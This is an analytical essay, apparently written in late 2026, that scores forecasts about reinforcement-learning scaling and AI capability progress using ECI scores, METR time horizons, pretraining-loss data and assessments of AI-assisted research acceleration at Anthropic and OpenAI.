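Most AI products that seem to learn from their users save notes without changing the model's weights. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Claude Code writes down their preferences and feedback. The software adds relevant notes to the model's input in later sessions. Robinson explains in *How we teach AI models* that a conversation does not change the model, so users have to record lessons as rules or skills.

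Notes avoid several of the problems above. A user can read and delete them, they needn't affect anyone else, and they can't overwrite the model's other skills. They also do something that Cursor's loop does not, since live RL on shared weights teaches the model what users want on average, while Patel wanted an assistant that learns one person's preferences. (Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations.)

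But notes lose information. Patel describes Claude Code undoing a hard-won optimisation because a summary had left out the reason for it. *When Memories Get Good* adds that notes can give a model the facts it needs, but gains in intelligence come only with the next trained model. So notes can make existing models more useful after RL gains slow, but they are a poor substitute for those gains.

Developers can also use feedback to improve the software around a model. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a product for accountants in which Codex helps turn problems from daily use into lasting improvements. Previously, engineers had to inspect failures and adjust instructions by hand.

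### What is in use at the end of 2026

A slower method, between live RL and notes, is to save data from use and train the next model on it. SpaceXAI, which has acquired Cursor according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), released Grok 4.5 in July. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* puts the data from programmers' real work with agents at trillions of tokens. Cursor also learns from use less directly, according to Robinson. It uses ratings, comments and user trials to find weaknesses, then builds harder training tasks that target them.

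| Method | What changes | How often | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live RL | Weights | Every 1.5 to 5 hours | Tab: over 400 million requests a day; Composer: billions of tokens per cycle |
| Saving data for the next model | Weights | With each new model | Grok 4.5: trillions of tokens |
| Memory | Notes outside the weights | During or between sessions | A feature of ChatGPT and Claude Code |

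The two detailed accounts of live RL are both from Cursor and cover Tab in 2025 and Composer 1.5 in early 2026. Aigazine reported, less reliably, that xAI put Grok 4.20 through a weekly cycle of collecting feedback, learning from it and testing the result on users. It is unclear whether this meant new weights each week. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, about a later model from Cursor and SpaceXAI, emphasises a larger base model and a longer RL run on problems that take many hours.

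## What did developers and sceptics predict, and what happened?

Developers who said in late 2024 and early 2025 that RL would keep models improving quickly were mostly right up to mid-2026. Outsiders who said RL compute would soon stop growing tenfold every few months were probably right too, but the slowdown in capability some of them thought might follow hadn't appeared by then. The boldest forecasts, about human-level AI by 2027, are not yet due.

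Many of these forecasts are loosely worded, so scoring them requires narrowing each one to a checkable claim and using a measure of progress that covers the whole period. The ECI and METR's time horizon both cover it, but they have different weaknesses.

### Did the frontier flatten in 2026?

Epoch AI takes every model that had the best ECI score when it came out and fits a straight line through those scores. The line for reasoning models runs through 13 records and rises 14 points a year. The line for models without reasoning training runs through 10 records, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and rises 6. These are some of the reasoning records:

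| Model | Release | ECI score | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

All 13 records are within about two points of the trend line, but the frontier seemed to stall after April 2026. Between 23 April and 13 August, the last release date in the data, the record rose by only 0.8 points, while the trend line rose by more than 4.

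Two earlier pauses looked much the same. The record rose by less than half a point in the 16 weeks before GPT-5 came out, and by 0.3 points in the 15 weeks between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each pause ended with a jump of more than two points. The 2026 pause also started high, with GPT-5.5 Pro 1.6 points above the line.

Individual developers kept improving their models during the pause. Anthropic's Opus line rose from 155.9 in April (Opus 4.7) to 161.6 in July (Opus 5), and Moonshot's Kimi from 151.0 to 157.3. Both were catching up with a record OpenAI had set with a Pro model, which uses extra compute on each answer.

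The scores are also too imprecise to settle a question about three months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and scores shift when Epoch adds results. In an earlier version of the index, Gemini 3 Pro was almost a point higher and GPT-5.2 more than a point lower. So when the index shows a gain of 0.8 points over four months, the true gain could be zero or three points.

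The pause is therefore weak evidence of flattening, though a longer pause would have been stronger evidence. By 17 September, Epoch's 90% range for a new record started at 162.5, equal to the August record. For early December, the trend line is at about 169 and the range starts at 165. Developers have released newer flagship models since Epoch took its data on 1 September. If the best score among them is below 165, that would be the first clear break in the trend.

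### Time horizons run into the limit of the test

METR's time horizon shows a similar change of pace. The 50% horizon rose only from about 5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, the month after OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

The same analysis found that ECI growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before those models came out. The estimated date can easily be off by a few months, but it is still a reason not to credit RL with the whole difference between 6 and 14 points a year.

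We can make a rough guess at the horizons of newer models from their ECI scores. If five points equal one doubling of the horizon, GPT-4.5 should have had a horizon of 31 minutes, given GPT-4o's 9 minutes. Its actual horizon was between 30 and 40 minutes. The same rule gives Claude Fable 5 a horizon of about 16 hours, but this estimate rises to 27 hours with 4.5 points per doubling and falls to 10 hours with 5.5.

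The true horizons may be longer, because developers have aimed so much of their RL at programming. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. Few people are better placed to forecast this measure, so her miss is a reason to be cautious about everyone else's forecasts.

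METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the best models of mid-2026 were already near or past the limit of the test. The horizon is therefore good evidence that progress didn't stop in 2025, but poor evidence about late 2026. METR might be unable to tell a model that can do 20-hour tasks from a successor that can do 40-hour tasks, and a real slowdown at that level would be just as hard to see.

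### December 2024 and January 2025: forecasts from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown pointed out that o1 had come out only three months earlier and said there was every reason to expect the trajectory to continue. His colleague Jason Wei expected reinforcement learning to bring much faster progress than pretraining, which had produced a new model every one to two years.

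Their evidence was strong. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25% of FrontierMath, compared with 2% for earlier models. Tamay Besiroglu, later of Mechanize, had not expected such a score until the end of 2025. But both researchers worked for the company selling the model, and the three-month gap made progress look somewhat faster than it was, because OpenAI had announced o1 after safety testing and o3 before it. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, seven months after the first version of o1.

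The frontier rose about 18 points a year from o1-mini to o3 and about 13 points a year from o3 to Claude Fable 5, so the trajectory in Brown's forecast continued at roughly three-quarters of its early speed. Wei was right about the pace of releases, because OpenAI set seven more records on the index in about a year after o3. Most of those gains were smaller than the one from o1 to o3.

A month later, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI was at a "crossover point" where RL had only just begun to scale, so a company could make large gains for little money. Three predictions followed from this.

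The first prediction was that the RL stage would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. No leading developer publishes this figure, but we can estimate it for Anthropic, whose 2026 models mostly took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. If a model just under that limit used half its FLOP for RL, the RL stage would cost $100 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP. An RL FLOP costs more, which raises the estimate to between $230 million and $700 million. Hundreds of millions therefore looks about right for the more expensive of these models. Billions looks too early for most of Anthropic's releases, though the largest models could be different.

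Amodei also said that several companies could produce good reasoning models at the time, but predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone moved up the scaling curve. So far this looks wrong. When DeepSeek-R1 came out, three developers (OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google) had a reasoning model within 7.5 points of the best ECI score. In August 2026, eight did, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

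On a more favourable reading, a "good" model is one that matches the best. DeepSeek has fallen further behind by that standard. R1 was about 3 points below o1, or two and a half months of progress at the trend rate. DeepSeek's best model in August 2026 was 7 points below the record, or about six months of progress. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had scores above 160.

Amodei may have been wrong to assume that each company has to pay to scale up reinforcement learning itself, since training on a stronger model's answers is much cheaper. In his essay, he explicitly took no position on whether DeepSeek had done this.

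The third and largest prediction was that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic each had at least a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the predicted number of chips has been reached, or nearly. The rest of the prediction has another year to come true.

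Amodei had an obvious interest in all three claims. He wrote the essay to defend American controls on chip exports to China, which matter much more if good models will soon need enormous numbers of chips. Investors in Anthropic would also have liked the forecast. These interests don't make the forecast wrong, but the claim that most directly supported export controls, that few companies would keep up, has been the least accurate.

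### Spring 2025: a bear case and a fast forecast

In March 2025, Thane Ruthenis (2025) predicted in *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that no known way of improving language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most things people can. Ruthenis cited the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and the failure of software agents on complex projects. Ruthenis had no product to sell, but had reason to hope that language models were the wrong approach to AGI, because the post also predicts that everyone will probably die within a year of someone finding the right one. Ruthenis admitted to nagging doubts on this point.

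The post deserves credit for making several checkable claims. One was that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. On the ECI, GPT-4.5 was 11.4 points above the original GPT-4, and GPT-5 was 12.4 points above GPT-4.5. The two gains are about equal given the margins of error, but the first took almost two years and the second a little over five months.

That makes the claim wrong on this measure. However, Ruthenis was mainly thinking of much larger pretrained models, and OpenAI built GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5, so whether a giant pretrained model would have disappointed remains untested. Ruthenis would also dispute the measure, having predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps" in advance. Because that forecast allows for any rise in benchmark scores, it is hard to refute with benchmarks.

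Ruthenis also claimed that RL would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". The evidence is still mixed. Commercial models have improved in domains where answers are harder to verify, but those gains may come from direct training in those domains. The small published experiments on transfer from mathematics fit the claim better than the commercial results do.

The bear case's predictions were least accurate in mathematics. Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 (without saying what score would count), but did not expect longer reasoning to lead to mathematics being "solved". Ruthenis wrote that if it did, the consequences might invalidate the post's other predictions. AI systems have since solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. They have not solved the whole subject, but this is far more than a reader of the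 post would have expected by 2026, and the caveat now applies to a good part of the argument.

The complaint about METR's test has held up better. Ruthenis argued that its tasks come in unrealistically clean settings, where solving the problem properly is also the easiest thing to do. Real projects have unclear goals and undocumented old mistakes. A model could double its horizon on clean tasks every few months while improving more slowly on messy ones, and the horizon wouldn't reflect that slower improvement.

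AI 2027, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, appeared a month after the bear case. *On AI 2027* (christyjestin, 2025) summarises it as predicting AGI in 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, soon after. christyjestin took it seriously because one of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had made similar predictions in 2021 that proved accurate apart from small errors in timing and detail. Errors of that size matter more for AI 2027, because a forecast only two years ahead can be wrong if it is one year early.

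It is too soon to score AI 2027's main prediction. When the forecasters graded the early part of the scenario in 2026, they found that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had expected, but AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The frontier's steady gain of 14 points a year is weak evidence either way, because AI 2027 depends on progress accelerating once AI does much of the research, and most of that acceleration was still to come.

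### Forecasts of compute

Josh You's May 2025 forecast covered both compute and capability. He predicted that RL compute would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. This was right for xAI, judging by the company's own description of Grok 4, but outsiders can't check it for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Epoch AI's forecast about capability was more cautious than people sometimes remember. It said that progress "may slow down" after the catch-up point, but also that reasoning models might keep improving quickly if better data and algorithms had caused most of the gains so far. Since these two statements together cover every outcome, no result could prove either of them wrong.

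A stricter version is that the frontier would rise more slowly in the year after September 2025, the early end of the estimated catch-up window, than in the year before. The record rose 13.4 points in the year to mid-September 2025 and 12.5 points in the following 11 months, a rate of about 13.6 points a year. This measure therefore showed no slowdown by August 2026. The test is not decisive, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have passed their catch-up points later than xAI, or not at all.

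You also thought it very likely that o3 was not at the ceiling in either scale or capability, and that was plainly right.

A month after You's forecast, SemiAnalysis argued for more optimism, calling RL scaling the critical path to better models. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel of the firm judged that major gains from more RL compute had since confirmed this. SemiAnalysis sells research on the industry and was judging its own forecast. The gains were real, but outsiders can't tell how much RL compute contributed to them. Anthropic's small training runs suggest that the largest increases in compute were not always necessary.

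In October 2025, Toby Ord, who had no apparent commercial interest in the answer, concluded that RL had one or perhaps two cheap tenfold increases left after GPT-5. He looks right as far as anyone can check, but that doesn't settle what his conclusion implies for capability.

The ECI allows a crude test. The frontier rose 4.4 points from o1 to o3, with ten times more RL compute. If RL produced all of that gain and each further tenfold increase added the same amount, the 12.5-point rise from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 would have taken about 700 times more RL compute. One or two tenfold increases would account for only 4.4 to 8.8 of those points, and even that is probably too high for RL compute alone, since o3 probably had other improvements too. Either returns to RL improved or something else contributed the rest of the gain.

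Ord and You were thus right about compute, but many readers took their predictions as a forecast of AI progress. Compute is easier for outsiders to predict because it is limited by chips, power and money, and anyone can look up those limits. Progress also depends on better data, algorithms and base models, which have no such public limits.

### Late 2025: is scaling over?

Opinion about AI changed much more than the ECI did. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how, after o1 and o3, many people came to expect AGI soon, grew more sceptical during 2025, and changed their minds again in early 2026, when many experts suddenly predicted an imminent takeoff. Over the same period, the ECI frontier stayed within about two points of a straight line. Part of the scepticism in 2025 coincided with the pauses before GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

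One well-known sceptic was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, expected an age of research from 2026, and doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform AI (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, far less than the largest developers spend, so its prospects depend on ideas mattering more than compute.

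Sutskever's prediction is too vague to score, because he didn't say how to tell when an age has ended. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's recent gains supports the prediction if it meant that research ideas would drive more of the progress. But if it meant that models would improve more slowly in 2026 until someone found a new approach, the first half of the year counts against it, because the frontier rose 7.4 points between mid-December and early June, slightly faster than the trend.

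Around the start of 2026, Gary Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that many would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns. He has long argued for combining neural networks with older, rule-based methods, and the post mentions the rise of this approach as a further sign. Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct.

Nobody disputes Marcus's claim of diminishing returns if it means returns per dollar, since log-linear returns always diminish that way. If he meant that progress per year was running out, the following six months showed no sign of it. Marcus also predicted that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027, which directly contradicts AI 2027 and nearly contradicts Amodei. Unlike most of the claims above, this prediction has a clear date, though people will surely argue about the definition of AGI.

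### September 2026: three researchers name dates

The most recent forecasts come from a conversation Patel hosted with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, and O'Neill runs model training at Baseten. All three work for companies that benefit if people expect AI to keep improving. Patel chose them partly because their employers let them talk, so none of them works at a developer with the largest training runs.

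They started from the view that RL had worked better than the field expected a year earlier, according to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese account of the discussion. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Here are their estimates, counted from September 2026:

| Milestone | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can do a remote office worker's month-long projects | About 1 year for a usable but uneven version | 3 years | About 1 year, or 2 if it has to work through a browser |
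| AI researchers become ten times as productive | 2 years | 2 years | 5 to 10 years |
| AI beats top human experts at all work done on a computer | 3 to 4 years | About 5 years | 5 to 10 years |

It is too early to score these predictions. O'Neill and Schulman roughly agree about the office worker but differ by at least three years about research productivity. O'Neill's reason is that faster coding doesn't help a researcher absorb the results and decide what to try next. Schulman made a similar point about current models, which may write far more code than a person without making anyone a hundred times more productive.

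Each also described how progress could fall short. Schulman has repeatedly seen people call a new model AGI and then find it dumb after about a month, and he thinks this could go on for longer than people expect. Millidge worries most that RL will generalise poorly, which would leave models good at every benchmark but not at real work, though RL already generalises to some extent in practice.

O'Neill's version bears most directly on RL scaling. When returns to pretraining diminished, RL provided new gains, and progress from the two together looked like a straight line. If returns to RL diminish as well, the line will continue only if someone finds a third method, which today's models may be unable to do. Every point on the ECI chart is compatible with this account, because the trend would look straight until a new method was needed and none had been found.

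### The scores so far

| Date | Forecaster | Claim, in a form that can be checked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Brown and Wei (OpenAI) | The frontier keeps rising at about the pace from o1 to o3, with frequent new models | Mostly right |
| January 2025 | Amodei | RL stages cost hundreds of millions, then billions | First half plausible, second unknown |
| January 2025 | Amodei | Fewer companies can make good reasoning models | Wrong so far |
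| March 2025 | Ruthenis | GPT-5 is a smaller step than GPT-4.5 was | Wrong on the ECI |
| March 2025 | Ruthenis | RL gains stay in fields with easy checks | Unsettled |
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project | AGI in 2027 | Too early |
| May 2025 | You | RL reaches the scale of the largest runs within about a year | Right for xAI, unknown for others |
| May 2025 | You | Progress may slow afterwards | Too vague; no slowdown by August 2026 |
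| October 2025 | Ord | One or two cheap tenfold increases remain | Probably right |
| November 2025 | Sutskever | The age of scaling is over | Too vague |
| Around January 2026 | Marcus | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Too early |

The developers' better record on capability is partly due to which forecasts were selected. They mostly predicted that a strong trend would continue, which is the easiest kind of forecast to get right until the trend breaks. The forecasts about the ECI frontier also all depend on the same trend line, so one year of slow progress would change several scores at once.

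### What do insiders know?

Insiders see results from the next model before anyone else. OpenAI's researchers had o3's scores at least four months before the public could use the model. At 14 ECI points a year, that is nearly 5 points of progress. Insiders also see training curves, so they know whether a score was still rising when a run ended, and which runs failed. You gave this kind of access as a reason to believe the confident statements from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and the next year of releases supported that judgement.

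But the advantage covers only the next model or two. When Amodei wrote that small amounts of RL gave huge gains, Anthropic was less than a month from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, and he presumably knew how well it worked. He could not have learned from any unreleased model that AI would surpass almost all humans by 2027, so he had to extend a trend to predict that, much as outsiders do.

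Insiders also have reasons to overstate. They need investors, recruits and sometimes a change in the law, and people who doubt the technology are less likely to take a job building it. They also choose which results to announce. OpenAI's headline result for o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, was 87.5%, but that setting used more compute than the contest allowed. Within the limit, o3 scored 75.7%. Both scores were impressive, but only the lower one measured what the model could do at a reasonable price.

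Insiders sometimes misjudge their own work. GPT-4.5 reportedly fell short of what OpenAI had hoped for. Schulman recalled the opposite error from OpenAI's early days, when people there suspected that predicting the next token could never produce intelligence because the important part of the signal would be lost in noise. They thought they would have to design a better objective, but next-token prediction worked.

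## What kept capability gains going in 2026?

The training stages after pretraining seem to have produced most of OpenAI's capability gains until about April 2026, and better base models probably contributed a growing share after that. At Anthropic, both the base models and the later training stages improved during the year, and AI systems were probably speeding up the research too. No published data shows how much of the gains came from extra RL compute.

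The candidate causes also overlap. A coding agent that saves a researcher a week raises a model's score only indirectly, by helping the researcher build a better base model, better RL tasks or a more efficient algorithm. So even if half of a year's gains depended on AI assistance, RL could still account for most of that year's gains.

### Three flat years, then a steep fall

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, had 0.761, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's and Anthropic's data. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732. These losses mean that GPT-4o gave the correct next token a geometric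 mean probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

Nearly all of that improvement is recent. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the much larger GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.876. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, or about 0.07 in a little over three years, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or almost 0.12 in nine months.

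Mowshowitz also estimates that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5.5 Pro set the ECI record in April 2026, scoring about 24 points above GPT-4.5. Longer thinking explains some of that gap, but a better base model can explain very little of it. Most of the steep fall in loss came after that record, with the GPT-6 models.

### How much of the fall is real?

Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but says the graph may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o to its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

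If a new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 with the old one, and loss would have improved by 0.045 more than the flat stretch shows. Spread over the three years, this would raise the early rate of improvement from 0.022 to about 0.036 a year. Loss since February 2026 would then have fallen about four times as fast as before, rather than seven times. A tokenizer change could explain some of the flatness, but not the steep fall, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

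The steep fall could be misleading for two other reasons. The test consists entirely of code, and Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data. A model trained on more code would do better on this test without improving as much elsewhere. Kaplan adds, in 机器之心's account, that developers can shift the loss by changing how the learning rate (the size of each update) declines at the end of pretraining, without hurting the model's performance after RL. He was describing how a company could make its loss look worse to stay under a limit, but a change of settings made for ordinary reasons could also make a new model look better by comparison.

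Anthropic's losses are a useful check because Anthropic measured them separately, on its own code. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that their levels can't be compared with OpenAI's for this reason, but their slopes can. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in June 2024 to 0.250 in April 2026, or 0.016 a year. It then fell to 0.225 in November for an unreleased model, or 0.043 a year, 2.7 times as fast. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the earlier figures are for released models. The speed-up is smaller if the end point is Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, which has a loss of 0.237.

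METR also thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and now gives a range of four to ten times for OpenAI, depending on the fit (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Two companies with separate tests both improved faster, so at least part of the acceleration is probably real, but the factor of seven is much less certain.

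gw (2026) argues in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, which could produce a real acceleration without a new discovery or AI doing the research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, five or six months then passed before GPT-6.2, and the largest pretraining runs usually take three or four. That would have given OpenAI time to apply the accumulated research and then use the compute it hadn't been using for pretraining. This seems the simplest explanation, though gw doesn't claim to know that it is true.

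### Models with nearly the same loss

Comparing models with nearly equal pretraining loss gives a rough natural experiment. If the base model has hardly improved but the finished model is much better, the gain must have come from something pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki includes several such comparisons. The scores below, as 机器之心 reports them, are on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which I'll call the AECI.

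| Earlier and later model | Pretraining loss | AECI score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 and 0.904 | 127 and 142.5 | 15.5 |
| o1 and o3 | 0.904 and 0.902 | 142.5 and 149 | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 and 0.279 | 130 and 132.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 and 0.279 | 132.9 and 140.5 | 7.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 0.250 and 0.248 | 169.9 and 174.6 | 4.7 |
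| Anthropic's internal model of August 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.238 and 0.237 | 175.8 and 179.4 | 3.6 |

The first four gains date from 2024 and 2025, when RL compute was growing quickly. The last two are more relevant to 2026. Fable 5 came out in June and Fable 5.1 in August, and the score rose by 4.7 points in about two months with almost no change in loss. Whatever Anthropic was doing after pretraining was evidently still working well that summer.

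*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to RL. RL as a method probably did contribute that much, but this doesn't tell us how much the RL compute contributed. Epoch AI points out that RL, inference compute and the use of reasoning tokens all increased within the same few months, and GPT-4o and o1 differ in all three. The comparison of o1 and o3 is cleaner because o3 had ten times as much RL compute, but OpenAI could also have improved its tasks and algorithms in between. In Ord's breakdown, longer answers accounted for most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over 3.6.

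Equal losses on code also don't prove that two models have the same base. One could be better at predicting medical text, for instance, and this test wouldn't show it.

GPT-4.5, by contrast, had a loss 0.028 below GPT-4o's and scored 137, ten points higher. If lower loss in the base model normally raised scores at that rate, OpenAI's further 0.141 drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points on its own. The actual gain was 27 points, from 149 to 176.4, including everything OpenAI gained from RL.

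So the number of points gained per unit of loss can't be constant. Some of GPT-4.5's ten points may come from better post-training, or the recent fall in loss may have added fewer points per unit, perhaps because some of it is an artefact. Either way, a forecaster can't convert the fall in loss into points and attribute the remaining points to RL.

### Did RL simply reach Anthropic later?

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused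 perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Readers also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help competitors.

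nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that goes back to 2024, offered a simpler explanation in November 2026. The ECI frontier began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but if we look at each company separately, only OpenAI sped up then. Anthropic's models showed no change of pace until late 2025, when they also began to improve about twice as fast. People attribute OpenAI's speed-up to RL and Anthropic's to coding agents, although the two look much alike. Perhaps, nostalgebraist suggests, Anthropic's is the same speed-up from large-scale RL, arriving a year later.

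The overall frontier supports this argument. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did before RL, as it would be if RL had doubled the pace in 2024 and coding agents had doubled it again in 2025. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025.

But Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025, so nostalgebraist has to assume that its RL stayed fairly small until late that year. This is possible, because Anthropic had room for a large increase even though its training runs were smaller than outsiders assumed. If a 2026 Claude model used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for RL, the maximum under an even split of a 10<sup>26</sup> total, that would be about 80 times what DeepSeek used for R1. Anthropic hasn't published the RL figures needed to check the assumption.

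A third possible cause is a better base model. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.029 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview (April 2026), the first of its larger models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the later trend is also 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. The bigger base model would then explain part of the gains METR measured, and either RL or AI assistance could explain the steeper trend.

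I think nostalgebraist is more likely to be right about the start of Anthropic's acceleration than about its continuation. The agents of late 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026, and RL was ready to scale. If Anthropic was only catching up on RL, its pace should now level off or fall back, whereas AI assistance should keep raising it as the models improve. The unreleased model of November 2026 scored 186.3, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2, which slightly favours a rising pace, but it is only one model and its loss was also lower.

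### How much did AI speed up the research?

Cotra believes that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic was slightly more cautious, stating in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

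We can work out how much extra research labour METR's guess implies. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast by itself. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 when compute for experiments stays the same. AI would therefore have to be worth as much as multiplying the research staff by

1.72<sup>1 ÷ 0.55</sup> ≈ 2.7

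That is a lot, but not absurd for a company whose models write most of its code. It is more than some informed people expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, although Anthropic had estimated 1.5 times or more in its September documentation for Opus 5.5.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) uses OpenAI's report on its own research to argue against METR's conclusion. OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July, and the growth in lines of code per person would naively suggest that they had become eight times as productive. But the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if coding agents had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a large effect at OpenAI too.

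The flat number of experiments is a serious problem for the strongest claims about coding agents, since researchers find out which ideas work by running experiments. Limited chips could explain it, because a researcher who can write code eight times as fast doesn't get eight times as many chips to run experiments on. Researchers could also learn more from the same number of experiments if agents help to design and analyse them. OpenAI's figures fit a real but limited speed-up better than no speed-up or an eightfold one.

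Google DeepMind gave different accounts of AI's role in its progress within two months. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

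The newest models may have changed the situation within a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a looser standard. I give the October account more weight because it included measurements. The pattern it describes might also appear elsewhere, with AI writing most of the code while something else holds progress to about its old rate.

### What follows for the forecasts

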